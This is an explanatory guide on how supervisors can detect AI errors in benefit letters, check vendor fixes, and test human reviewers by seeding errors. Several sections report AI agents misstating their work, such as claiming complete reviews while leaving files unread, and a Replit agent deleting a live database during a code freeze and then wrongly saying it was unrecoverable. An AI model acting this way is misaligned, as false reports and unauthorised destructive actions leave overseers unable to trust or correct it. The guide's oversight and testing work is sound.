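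The supervisor then saves copies of the letter, the draft, the log entries and the claimant's file as it stands that day, and asks the vendor to keep its own records of the case. A caseworker who later deletes a duplicate document to tidy the file could be deleting the cause of the error.

Mr Reid's file contains two payslips for April, each for £940. One is a photograph he uploaded, and the other is a scan of a copy his employer posted. Both have the same date and payroll number, and his bank statement shows a single payment of £940. So the letter is wrong, and double counting is the obvious explanation. Asking the system whether it counted the payslip twice would not help, because its answer would also need checking.

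To find out whether this is one error or a pattern, the supervisor looks for files with the same unusual feature. Suppose the case-file software finds that 120 of the last 2,000 files contain two payslips for the same month. The supervisor picks 30 of them at random and compares the income in each letter with the payslip, then does the same for 30 files without duplicates. The letter gives double the real income in 11 of the files with duplicates and in none of the files without them.

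Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that wide, so this is a pattern. By the Wilson method, the fault affects between 22% and 54% of the 120 letters, or roughly 26 to 65 people. Even with 30 correct letters, the error rate among files without duplicates could still be as high as 10%. If the supervisor had found no other doubled incomes, Mr Reid's letter might have been an isolated error. Running his file several more times would then show whether the system doubles his income every time or only occasionally.

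The supervisor may also notice that all 11 files contain a photograph and a scan, while the other 19 contain the same computer file twice. Without technical training, the supervisor can't say why that matters, but it's probably the most useful clue to pass on.

The office should decide in advance who has the authority to pause the system. Whether to pause it depends on how much harm the next wrong letters would do, how easily the office could undo that harm, and how long a repair will take. Someone wrongly refused can lose their home, but stopping all 2,000 letters would delay payments to people whose letters are correct. Here the office can hold back only the drafts for files with duplicate payslips, about 28 a week, and have caseworkers write those letters by hand. It also has to find the people who already received a wrong letter, correct their awards and give them more time to appeal.

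It is better to ask technical staff "In these 11 files, did version 4.3 receive both copies of the payslip and add them together, and did version 4.2 do the same?" than "Is the system working properly?", because they can answer yes to the second question in good faith. They can run Mr Reid's case with one copy of the payslip and then with two. Only they can find out whether the fault lies in the AI model or in the software that feeds it documents, which update introduced it, and whether duplicate rent or savings documents cause the same error.

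### What each source leaves out

Each source of reports misses different failures. Mr Reid's complaint reached the supervisor only because he knew his own wages, noticed the error, phoned, and spoke to someone who wrote it down.

| Source | What it tends to leave out | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Errors they missed, and errors they corrected without telling anyone | Compare drafts with posted letters and look for repeated corrections |
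| The public | Errors in their favour, and errors they can't recognise | Check a random sample of awards as well as refusals |
| The vendor | Faults it knows about but hasn't mentioned to this office | Ask in writing for its list of known faults, including those other customers have reported |
| Automatic alerts | Wrong outputs that look normal to the software | Have technical staff trigger an alert and see who hears about it |
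| The AI system | Work it skipped, and failures it reports as successes | Check the result in a record the system didn't write |

A caseworker who corrects the income in a draft has prevented a wrong letter and may see nothing to report, but the fault remains and the next caseworker may miss it. An alert might go off if the system can't read a payslip, but a wrong income of £1,880 would not trigger one because the figure is ordinary. The sources can also overlap. If the vendor's monthly report counts only the complaints that the office forwarded, it isn't a second source.

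### Horizon

The Post Office's Horizon system shows how failure reports can be lost at each of these points. Horizon is conventional accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, that British post offices began using in 1999. It sometimes showed false losses in a branch's accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for these losses.

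Postmasters, who run the branches, began to complain almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Some Fujitsu employees had known before then that it could produce false figures. The inquiry also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office told each of seven postmasters who had problems with Horizon that nobody else was having any, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health*. The magazine published an investigation into their cases in 2009.

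Senior managers received similar assurances. In August 2010 the Post Office's head of branch accounting, Rod Ismay, sent the managing director and other executives an internal review that he described as objective. In the review, *Horizon* (2010), Ismay wrote that the system was robust, had tamper-proof logs and no "backdoors", and that the missing money was due to theft in the branches. He cited the Post Office's success in court, where 169 of 230 cases since 2005 had ended in a guilty verdict. But this reasoning was circular, because the prosecutions relied on Horizon's figures to prove that money was missing.

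Ismay later told the inquiry that the managing director had asked for reasons to be confident in Horizon. Ismay said he had relied on what colleagues in IT and a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, told him. According to Computer Weekly, he agreed that the review should have called their statements "untested assertions".

Technical staff knew more. Fujitsu's *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes*, from autumn 2010, describe a fault that had begun in May, three months before Ismay's review. When a branch closed its accounts and the cash didn't match, Horizon displayed an option to move the difference to a holding account. If the user pressed "cancel" and then carried on, the difference disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts, so branch staff would believe the accounts had balanced.

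This fault had affected about 40 branches, and nobody had told them. The software generated an error code each time, but only Fujitsu could see it. Jenkins wrote that staff should have opened a fault record for every code, but that he didn't believe they had. Branches that noticed the problem had little incentive to report it, because the amount that vanished was usually a loss. The largest amount Jenkins had found was £30,611.16, and he couldn't yet tell whether it was a loss or a gain.

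Post Office staff from IT, security and finance were listed as attending the meeting, so knowledge of the fault wasn't confined to Fujitsu. The risks listed in the notes include branches losing confidence in Horizon and the fault affecting court cases. One remedy the group considered was for Fujitsu to write a new figure into a branch's accounts, which is hard to reconcile with Ismay's assurance that there was no back door.

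Comparing each branch's balance with the central accounts would have exposed this fault, and Jenkins noted that the Post Office should be able to see the differences there itself. But the comparison would miss a false loss that appeared in both sets of accounts. To catch those, someone independent of the Post Office and Fujitsu needed to work out what a disputed branch should have held, using receipts, bank records and cash deliveries, and search Fujitsu's fault records for similar cases. Those records were available to search, and at a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), a barrister cited an expert's analysis of some 57,000 of them.

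The Post Office considered and rejected an outside review in 2010. Ismay wrote in his report that people would still have asked "what if", that the accountancy firms would have added caveats, and that the Post Office would have had to disclose any investigation in court. He added that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, all its criminal prosecutions would have had to stop. None of these concerns about a review was evidence that Horizon worked. According to The Independent, Ismay accepted at the inquiry that 2010 had been an opportunity to discover the flaws "a decade earlier than we did". When the Post Office finally hired outside investigators in 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, they found major problems.

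### When an AI system reports on its own work

Horizon at least generated an error code when its figures disagreed. An AI agent usually reports in fluent prose, and a false report may trigger no alert. If the letter office asks an agent to find every letter with a doubled income, and the agent replies that it has checked all 120 files and corrected 44 letters, the supervisor has to decide how far to trust that reply.

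The best evidence from everyday use comes from programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents had written for software developers with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported. Most reports contained several claims, and judging by the paper's other figures, roughly a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful.

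The agents had often done real work. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong place. Another changed some code and announced that it had repaired a database, but the change did nothing, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

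Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a task closer to the job in the letter office. They asked 12 AI models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to report how they had done it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In those runs, it claimed a complete review 53% of the time, failed to mention the gap 28% of the time, and admitted that the review was incomplete only about one time in five.

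The researchers had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these faults, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Requiring agents to share the work among several helper agents increased the number of files read, but when some were still left out, the reports were no more honest. More capable models from the same company weren't more honest about gaps either. The 68% figure shouldn't be applied to other work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

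Other studies measured how often an agent claims success after failing. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents that control robots did so in 15% to 34% of failed attempts, depending on the setup. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a rate of 76% on a set of tasks in everyday phone and computer apps, among agents that gave an explicit signal when they finished. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%, so an office can't assume that another product's rate applies to its own.

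For an important job, an agent's report of success may not add much to the supervisor's confidence. Suppose an agent completes 90 of every 100 jobs, and reports success on all of those and on half of its failures. It will report 95 successes, five of them false. The supervisor could be 90% confident that a job had succeeded before reading the report, and about 95% confident afterwards.

People notice some of these false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of agents going wrong and found that 10.3% involved an agent misstating what it had done. In one, an agent failed to update one of 15 files but said it had, and the user found out only later. These accounts can't include false reports that nobody discovered.

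Having another AI system check the report helps if it can also read the record of what the agent did. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the reports and the records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a more detailed procedure that listed the kinds of discrepancy to look for, it found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. An AI checker that relies on the report's wording is likely to do worse, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the job is complete.

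### The Replit database

The best-known false account of a failure came from a coding agent made by Replit. In July 2025 a technology entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent when it deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When he questioned the agent, it produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that he couldn't restore the database to an earlier state, but he recovered the data himself.

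The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether it could be reversed, which was the more urgent question. Someone who believed the whole report might have started rebuilding months of work by hand. Admitting a mistake doesn't make the rest of an agent's report reliable, so someone who knows how the backups work needs to check any claim of permanent damage immediately.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). A supervisor should give that explanation no weight, because a language model can produce it whatever the cause was, and it doesn't identify anything to repair. It is more useful to ask why the agent could change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

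Later summaries of an incident can be wrong too. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, has a summary marked as AI-generated. The entry refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered his data. It also states that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error.

A supervisor can treat an AI-written report as a list of separate claims and check the ones that affect what happens next.

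| Claim in the agent's report | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 120 files." | Ask for the income in each file, look up ten of them, and see whether the agent found the 11 letters already known to be wrong |
| "I have sent the corrected letters." | Compare the list with the print room's record |
| "The old records can't be recovered." | Ask whoever runs the backups to try |
| "I misunderstood the instruction." | Set it aside, and ask technical staff what access allowed the action |

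### Checking that a fault is fixed

Two weeks after Mr Reid's complaint, the vendor writes that version 4.4 fixes the double counting. That could mean that the vendor has found the cause, that Mr Reid's letter now comes out right, or that someone has changed some code and expects it to work. The letters already sent may still be uncorrected. Fujitsu's change to Horizon was meant to stop amounts vanishing in future, but according to the notes, it wouldn't correct branch accounts that were already wrong.

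The supervisor should start by running Mr Reid's file and the 11 others on the old version, if the vendor can still provide it. If the old version no longer doubles the incomes, something else has changed and the test can't show that the update fixed anything. If the old version still doubles them and the new version gets all 12 files right on several runs each, the update has very likely fixed those cases.

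The vendor has probably used the same 12 files to develop the repair, so the office also needs files the vendor hasn't seen. Technical staff or caseworkers can make up 30, each with a photograph and a scan of the same payslip. If all 30 letters are right, the fault could still affect up to about one such file in ten, but that is a clear improvement on doubling the income every time.

A repair can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the vendor has told the system to ignore any payslip for the same amount as another. This corrects Mr Reid's income, but a woman with two jobs that each pay £940 is now assessed on only one of them, and a man who gets £235 a week appears to earn £235 a month. Both would receive too much money, so neither has much reason to complain, and the office might later demand the excess back. The test needs several files like these, where matching payslips record separate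 payments. The office should then rerun its fixed set of 100 cases to check that the update hasn't broken anything else.

It helps to ask the vendor what it changed. "The software now compares payroll numbers before it adds payslips together" describes something technical staff can inspect and test. "We have instructed the model to be more careful with duplicates" is less reassuring, since a model may not follow an instruction every time. The Replit agent deleted the database despite instructions not to act without approval. Only technical staff can establish whether the change removes the cause or only hides it in the cases people happened to test.

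In his note on Horizon, Jenkins sensibly proposed testing a correction before anyone applied it to live records. He suggested copying one branch's data to a test system, making the correction there and closing the accounts to see whether they came out right. He also wanted a monthly search for the error codes in case the new alert process missed any. The letter office could similarly try its corrections on copies of a few files, then check a sample of letters with duplicate payslips every month until the fault has not recurred for a while.

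Vendors sometimes offer a simpler proof, which is that nobody has complained since the update. The office's own figures show how little that proves. In the sample, 11 of 30 letters with duplicate payslips were wrong, which suggests about 44 wrong letters among the 120. Only Mr Reid complained. If each wrong letter has a one in 44 chance of leading to a complaint, then the chance of hearing nothing about the next 44 is

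(43/44)⁴⁴ ≈ 36%

So even if the update had fixed nothing, the office would go a month without a complaint more than a third of the time. A month without complaints is somewhat better evidence that the update worked when the supervisor knows that reports get through. To test this, a colleague can phone the office with an invented complaint about doubled wages, and the supervisor can check whether it arrives, how long it takes, and whether it still mentions double counting.

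## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A supervisor who can't judge an AI model can still measure how well people check its work. In the letter office, the monthly audit estimates how many wrong letters go out, and the log shows how long each review took, but neither shows how many faulty drafts the caseworkers stopped. To find out, the supervisor can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts and count how many the caseworkers catch.

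Many offices would rely on paperwork instead of testing their reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to show that human oversight meets the EU AI Act. An auditor can go through a checklist, with questions such as whether reviewers have had training and whether there is a stop button. Or somebody can test whether reviewers detect errors and step in. Langer and colleagues point out that an office can pass the checklist without effective oversight, but that proper testing takes a lot of time and expertise. Seeding errors is a test of this kind that takes fairly little of either.

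### How to seed errors

The idea of testing whether reviewers catch errors is older than AI. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark that artificial signals might help radar operators and factory inspectors work better.

The office should start with mistakes the system has made, taken from complaints and past audits. A draft with planted errors might use the wrong month's payslip, give an appeal deadline that is a week late, or leave out the claimant's note that she has lost her job. Invented errors tend to be too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes testing AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them immediately. Making good ones required deleting text as well as adding mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their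 main measure.

The supervisor then mixes the seeded drafts with the real ones, at irregular times and across all the caseworkers. Seeded drafts should be rare, but not so rare that the count takes years. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) suggests planting an error in about one in every thousand AI-drafted emails from doctors to patients. At that rate the letter office would plant two a month and take over two years to reach 50, while a rate of one in 40 would produce 50 in a month.

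No seeded letter should reach a claimant. Technical staff need to build and test a block that stops these letters from being printed, even if a caseworker approves them. Once the caseworker has decided, the screen can show the planted error and restore the original draft. The caseworker still has to review that draft, because it may contain a real error. The office should leave urgent letters, such as those about emergency payments, out of the test, because even a short delay could do harm.

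If the office counted only caught errors, a caseworker who rejects everything would score well. So the office should also choose 50 drafts that two experienced people have confirmed are correct, and count how many the caseworkers question.

### Thirty catches out of 50

Suppose the first month gives these results:

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong income | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong appeal deadline | 15 | 12 |
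| Missing fact that would change the decision | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

The caseworkers caught 60%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 72%. They also questioned three of the 50 correct drafts, which took time but didn't put any mistakes into the letters.

The supervisor can now estimate how often the system itself is wrong. The audit found that 4% of issued letters were wrong, and these are the errors that the caseworkers missed. If they miss 40% of faulty drafts, then

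share of drafts with errors = 4% / (1 − 0.6) = 10%

That is 200 faulty drafts a month, of which the caseworkers correct 120 and miss 80. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the true share of faulty drafts could be from about 7% to 14%, and the uncertainty in the audit widens that range. The estimate is still useful for checking the vendor's claims.

The calculation assumes that real errors are as hard to spot as seeded ones, and that caseworkers don't add errors of their own. The first assumption could easily fail. In the table, caseworkers caught most of the wrong deadlines but few of the missing facts. If 60% of the system's real errors were missing facts, 30% wrong incomes and 10% wrong deadlines, the same caseworkers would catch only about 45% of them. The share of faulty drafts would then be about 7%, so the office would have overrated its caseworkers and underrated the system.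 If the seeded errors were harder to spot than real ones, the office would make the opposite mistake.

A slower method avoids the problem by using only real errors. The office picks 400 claims at random and checks both the draft and the posted letter for each. At the rates above, it would find about 40 faulty drafts, 16 of which went out uncorrected. This measures the catch rate almost as precisely as 50 seeded errors do. At 15 minutes a file, it takes 100 hours. Doing it once a year would show whether the seeded errors are realistic.

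### Evidence from airport security

Airports have long used the same method to test screeners, the security officers who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener finds out immediately whether the object was real, and then looks at the bag again without the added image.

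*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners. The software inserted an image into 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of these. Screeners who spotted more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure a real skill, although an earlier study the paper cites found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

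However, screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% on inserted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. The letter office should expect the same bias and treat 60% as a probable upper estimate of the share of real errors caught.

The airport results also show that a few seeded errors reveal little about one person. Telling stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum recommended reliability took about 100 images per screener. The higher reliability that experts recommend when a score has consequences for someone took 214 on average. If five caseworkers share 50 seeded errors a month, each gets ten, and reaching 214 would take about 21 months. The number needed would be different for letters, but ten is far too few to justify a warning or a bonus.

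### Trials with AI output

Much less evidence exists about routinely seeding errors in AI output. Hunter and colleagues proposed a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students, some of whom would get deliberately wrong AI advice and then feedback on how they had handled it. They reported no results.

Researchers have often planted errors to study how people use AI, though. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a study that used the method outside programming, planting errors in AI-written plans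 for office tasks.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) includes a small study that tested reviewers on mistakes an agent had made itself. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent had completed tasks such as working out the price of aquarium tickets. They recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen presented the work, and spent five to nine minutes on each answer. They did best when the screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but each display was used with different tasks, which may explain the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

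These studies agree with the experiments on wrong AI advice, but they don't show whether regular seeding would make reviewers better at catching errors.

### Objections to seeding errors

Some staff will object that the office is deceiving them. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people may become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment. The office can tell everyone in advance that it plants errors, how often it does so, and what it does with the results, and keep secret only which drafts contain the errors. Airport screeners know about the inserted images, and many companies send their staff fake scam emails. Knowing about the test may make caseworkers more careful, but the office can't assume they would stay as careful if the testing stopped.

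Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting errors, warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may later use the data to judge individuals. The office can reduce that risk by reporting results only for the team as a whole. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Covert Testing* explains that undercover tests at airports are meant to expose weaknesses in training, procedures or technology, not to catch out individual officers. In the letter office, the reviewers' clearest weakness is spotting missing facts. Adding a review step in which the caseworker reads the file before the draft would probably help more than telling people to concentrate.

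Seeding also takes time. Reviewing 50 extra drafts a month at 12 minutes each takes ten hours, and preparing them might take another ten. This is probably worth it for a few months, or after a big change, but an office with few errors and little at stake could reasonably do it less often.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded errors, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with inserted weapons. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Buser and colleagues found that the average score at the airport they studied rose over four years, but they couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

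The letter office can make its seeded errors harder to recognise by replacing them regularly and having several people write them. It can also ask caseworkers afterwards whether anything gave the errors away. If the catch rate for seeded errors rises from 60% to 85% while the audit keeps finding that 4% of letters are wrong, caseworkers may have learned to recognise the seeded errors, or the system may have got worse. Comparing drafts with the posted letters would help to show which.

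### Twelve minutes a letter

Reviewing 2,000 letters a month at 12 minutes each takes 400 hours, roughly the full working time of three people. An office that bought the system to save money may be tempted to cut those hours.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of what would happen. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

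1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If caseworkers catch 60% of errors in 12 minutes, κ is about 13 minutes, and in six minutes they would catch about 37%. The second six minutes add less than the first because there are fewer errors left to find.

| | 12 minutes a letter | 6 minutes a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review a month | 400 | 200 |
| Faulty drafts caught, out of 200 | 120 | 74 |
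| Wrong letters posted | 80 | 126 |

Halving the checking time would save 200 hours and let through 46 more wrong letters, or about 4.3 hours saved for each extra error. Lijo calls this kind of figure the break-even cost. If correcting a wrong letter takes more than 4.3 hours of staff time, including any appeal, the office loses time by checking faster. The calculation leaves out the harm to the claimant, who might miss a month's rent.

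Lijo's model uses no new data about people. Caseworkers who know where the errors usually are might catch well over 37% in six minutes, while those who stop opening the files might catch almost none. The supervisor can measure their actual catch rate by seeding errors before and after a change in workload.

Reviewers' beliefs about a system's accuracy may matter as much as the time they have. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each document and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react less strongly, but the result is a reason for the office to test a vendor's accuracy claim before repeating it to caseworkers.

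Review can remove most errors in some kinds of work. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

Even with enough time, reviewers may get worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways this could happen to people who oversee AI agents. People who keep approving an agent's requests may stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who only check the work may also lose the skill to do it, because they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues trace this second worry to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared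 to take over from a failing machine as it does more of the work.

Their evidence for approval fatigue is fairly thin. They cite a page by Anthropic, a working paper, an online encyclopedia with an anonymous author, and a 2013 study of boredom in people who supervised several unmanned vehicles. They don't say how quickly attention falls or how many approvals are too many.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced a tool that highlights growths. It covered 1,443 bowel examinations carried out without AI in the three months on either side of the tool's introduction. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is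 worrying because the doctors were experienced.

The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the drop. It compared two periods, without a group of doctors who never used the tool, and the patients may have differed between the periods. Critics have also pointed out that the centres became much busier. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths even if their skills hadn't changed. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

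Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with an AI chatbot have weaker connections between brain regions while they work, but that evidence doesn't show whether they catch errors. None of these studies tested whether people get worse at reviewing an agent's actions after months of approving them.

Other parts of the paper are argument. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest, as a potential problem, that agents trained on the approvals of tired people may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that people only evaluate the results of a search, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well people will adapt.

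### Choosing a remedy

The supervisor can use seeded errors to investigate why caseworkers miss errors before choosing a remedy. If caseworkers miss more errors late in a session, they are probably tired. If they catch more when they have twice as long, the workload is too high. If they still can't find the error when told that a letter contains one and given an hour to look, they don't know the rule or have lost the skill.

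One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals, which gives people more time for each. Suppose the letter office has only 200 hours for review. It could spend six minutes on every letter and catch about 74 of the 200 faulty drafts, or spend 12 minutes on half the letters and send the rest unchecked. If it picked that half at random, it would catch only 60. By Lijo's model, the second plan is better only if the chosen half contains more than about 61% of the faulty drafts. The office therefore needs good evidence about which letters go wrong, and must keep auditing a random sample of the unchecked ones. The plan may also be illegal. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and that regulators don't accept a token human review.

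With an AI agent, the office can reduce the number of approvals without leaving anything unchecked. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent prepare a complete piece of work and then showing all the changes together. If a change of earnings involves six actions, the caseworker would see the payslip, the new payment and the letter side by side, and approve all six actions at once before any takes effect.

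Rotating reviewers between tasks is better suited to tiredness. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% and then declined faster as the shift went on. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Caseworkers could alternate between reviewing drafts and answering the phone. The best interval for letters may be much longer than 20 minutes, and rotation won't help people who have too little time for each letter.

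Regular work without the AI is the most direct remedy for loss of skill. The World Economic Forum article, an opinion piece, compares it to pilots having to fly regularly without autopilot. Neither that article nor Mitchell and colleagues' paper reports a trial of whether such practice preserves the ability to catch AI errors. Working without the AI also takes more time than the other two remedies. If caseworkers wrote 100 letters a month from scratch at 40 minutes each, they would spend 67 hours, 47 more than they would spend reviewing the drafts.

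Besides giving the caseworkers practice, these decisions give the supervisor something to compare with the system's drafts for the same claims. A senior caseworker can also mark a sample of the decisions. If the caseworkers' accuracy on claims of similar difficulty falls over a year, they may be losing the skill.

The office needs about 150 seeded errors before any change and another 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. At 50 seeded errors a month, the test takes six months.

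## Dividing oversight between supervisors and technical staff

To seed errors safely, the letter office needs a supervisor who knows which mistakes matter and technical staff who can keep the seeded letters from reaching the printer. Most of the other checks also require both kinds of knowledge. The office has to decide who does each check, who acts on a bad result and who may stop the system, preferably before a problem occurs.

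### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or blocks a single output before it does harm, as a caseworker does with a wrong draft. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many outputs and change what causes them. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and the contract, for example by making a vendor retrain its model.

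Their main example is a hospital tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient. Clinical safety officers track false alarms and missed bleeds over time, and a committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has done badly, then tells the hospital's digital team and the vendor. So the person who decides to suspend the tool is responsible for patients and may know little about the software.

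A non-technical supervisor can do a lot in the systemic layer, where people can change the work and the staffing as well as the AI model. The letter office's supervisor can't retrain the system, but can stop using it for redundancy claims or give caseworkers more time for each draft.

The main argument for separate layers is that each has evidence the others lack. Few of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their system was failing, but somebody who compared its answers with confirmed diagnoses would have seen it quickly. People can also pass on problems they can't solve. For example, a caseworker who finds that the system missed a payslip can report it to someone who can repair the software that supplies the documents.

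Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces harm, but nobody has shown that the layers do this. They developed the framework from a research seminar in 2025 and tried a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they didn't measure whether errors or injuries fell. They also found that completing it in depth required people who knew the work, the technology and AI governance. Each extra layer also adds a handover where a warning can get lost.

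### Justifying a system before use

The layers apply once an organisation has decided to use a system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should demand more evidence before making that decision. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as European data protection law does. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition.

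Green found that policies requiring human oversight rarely cite evidence that people can provide it, and that most research suggests they can't do so reliably. These policies may make matters worse, because a faulty system looks safe once a person has to approve its decisions, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the system fails.

Green's alternative has two stages. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, whoever oversees it. The agency would then publish its justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm.

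The letter office could produce much of this evidence with a trial on 400 past claims. Some caseworkers would review the system's drafts and others would write letters from scratch, but the office wouldn't mail any of the letters. Senior staff would then count the errors in both sets of letters.

Michigan's fraud system is a good argument for Green's rule. The state later reversed 85% of the findings the computer made alone. If the system's findings on test cases had been even roughly as bad, checking ten files by hand would have exposed the problem before the agency accused anyone. It is also easier to reject a system before an organisation depends on it. When the Post Office decided against an outside review of Horizon in 2010, it already had years of prosecutions to defend.

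The strongest objection is that the rule requires proof that the new system works but not that the existing process does. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than officials. If caseworkers working alone get 8% of letters wrong, a year spent waiting for approval could harm more claimants than it protects. The trial on past claims would at least reveal this problem, because it measures both the new system and the existing process.

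Updates are a more practical difficulty, because a justification describes one version and the letter system's vendor releases a new one every few weeks. No public body could hold a consultation on each. The public could instead approve the system's purpose, the tests for each update and the error rate at which the office must stop using the system. People who aren't statisticians can reasonably judge whether a 4% error rate in benefit letters is too high.

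Later research is also more encouraging about human oversight than Green is. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when teams could see a risk score, although the teams often departed from it. Researchers learned this only by running a trial, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. Green's criticism also concerns only people's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, so it applies to the caseworker who approves a draft but not to the supervisor who audits letters each month.

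### What the EU AI Act asks of each side

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system and divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's web pages *Article 14* and *Article 26* give the current wording.

| | Provider, under Article 14 | Deployer, under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively | Use it according to the instructions |
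| Oversight measures | Build them in, specify them for the deployer, or both | Organise staff and resources to implement them |
| The people | Enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
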